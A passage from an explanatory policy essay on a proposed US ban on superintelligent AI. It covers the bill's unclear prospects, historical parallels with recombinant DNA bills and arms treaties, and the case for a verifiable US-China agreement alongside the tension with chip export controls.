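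The bill's prospects are also poor or at least unclear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear because the sponsors had not yet released the full text. The bill has not become law. In the 1970s Congress considered sixteen bills on recombinant DNA and passed none, and gene splicing did not yet have an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars to defend it. If the bill did pass, it would cover the five best-supplied developers, which are all American or belong to American companies. Chinese developers would then be about three months behind the point where those five stopped.

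So an American law would probably need a supporting agreement with China, and the bill directs the government to seek one. The two governments now have a dialogue on AI. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to use it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress in AI and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. This would create an option for later, much like the tools the employees asked for in July, without requiring either side to stop anything.

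Hunt cites earlier treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on dangerous technologies. Both countries also have reason to fear an AI that neither can control, which gives them more in common than two states that fear only each other's missiles. But the Soviet Union engineered biological weapons for years after signing a 1972 treaty that banned them, and laboratories and data centers are harder to monitor from outside than missile silos.

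American policy also works against an agreement. If the United States asks China to accept limits while cutting off its chip supply to preserve a lead, Chinese officials may suspect what some Europeans suspected in 1975, that the people calling for restraint were running a "closed shop". American officials can reply that the chip controls are their only leverage, and that China would have less reason to negotiate without them. An agreement that both sides could trust would need inspectors who can see what the chips are being used for, and IFP is still asking the two governments to prepare for such inspections.
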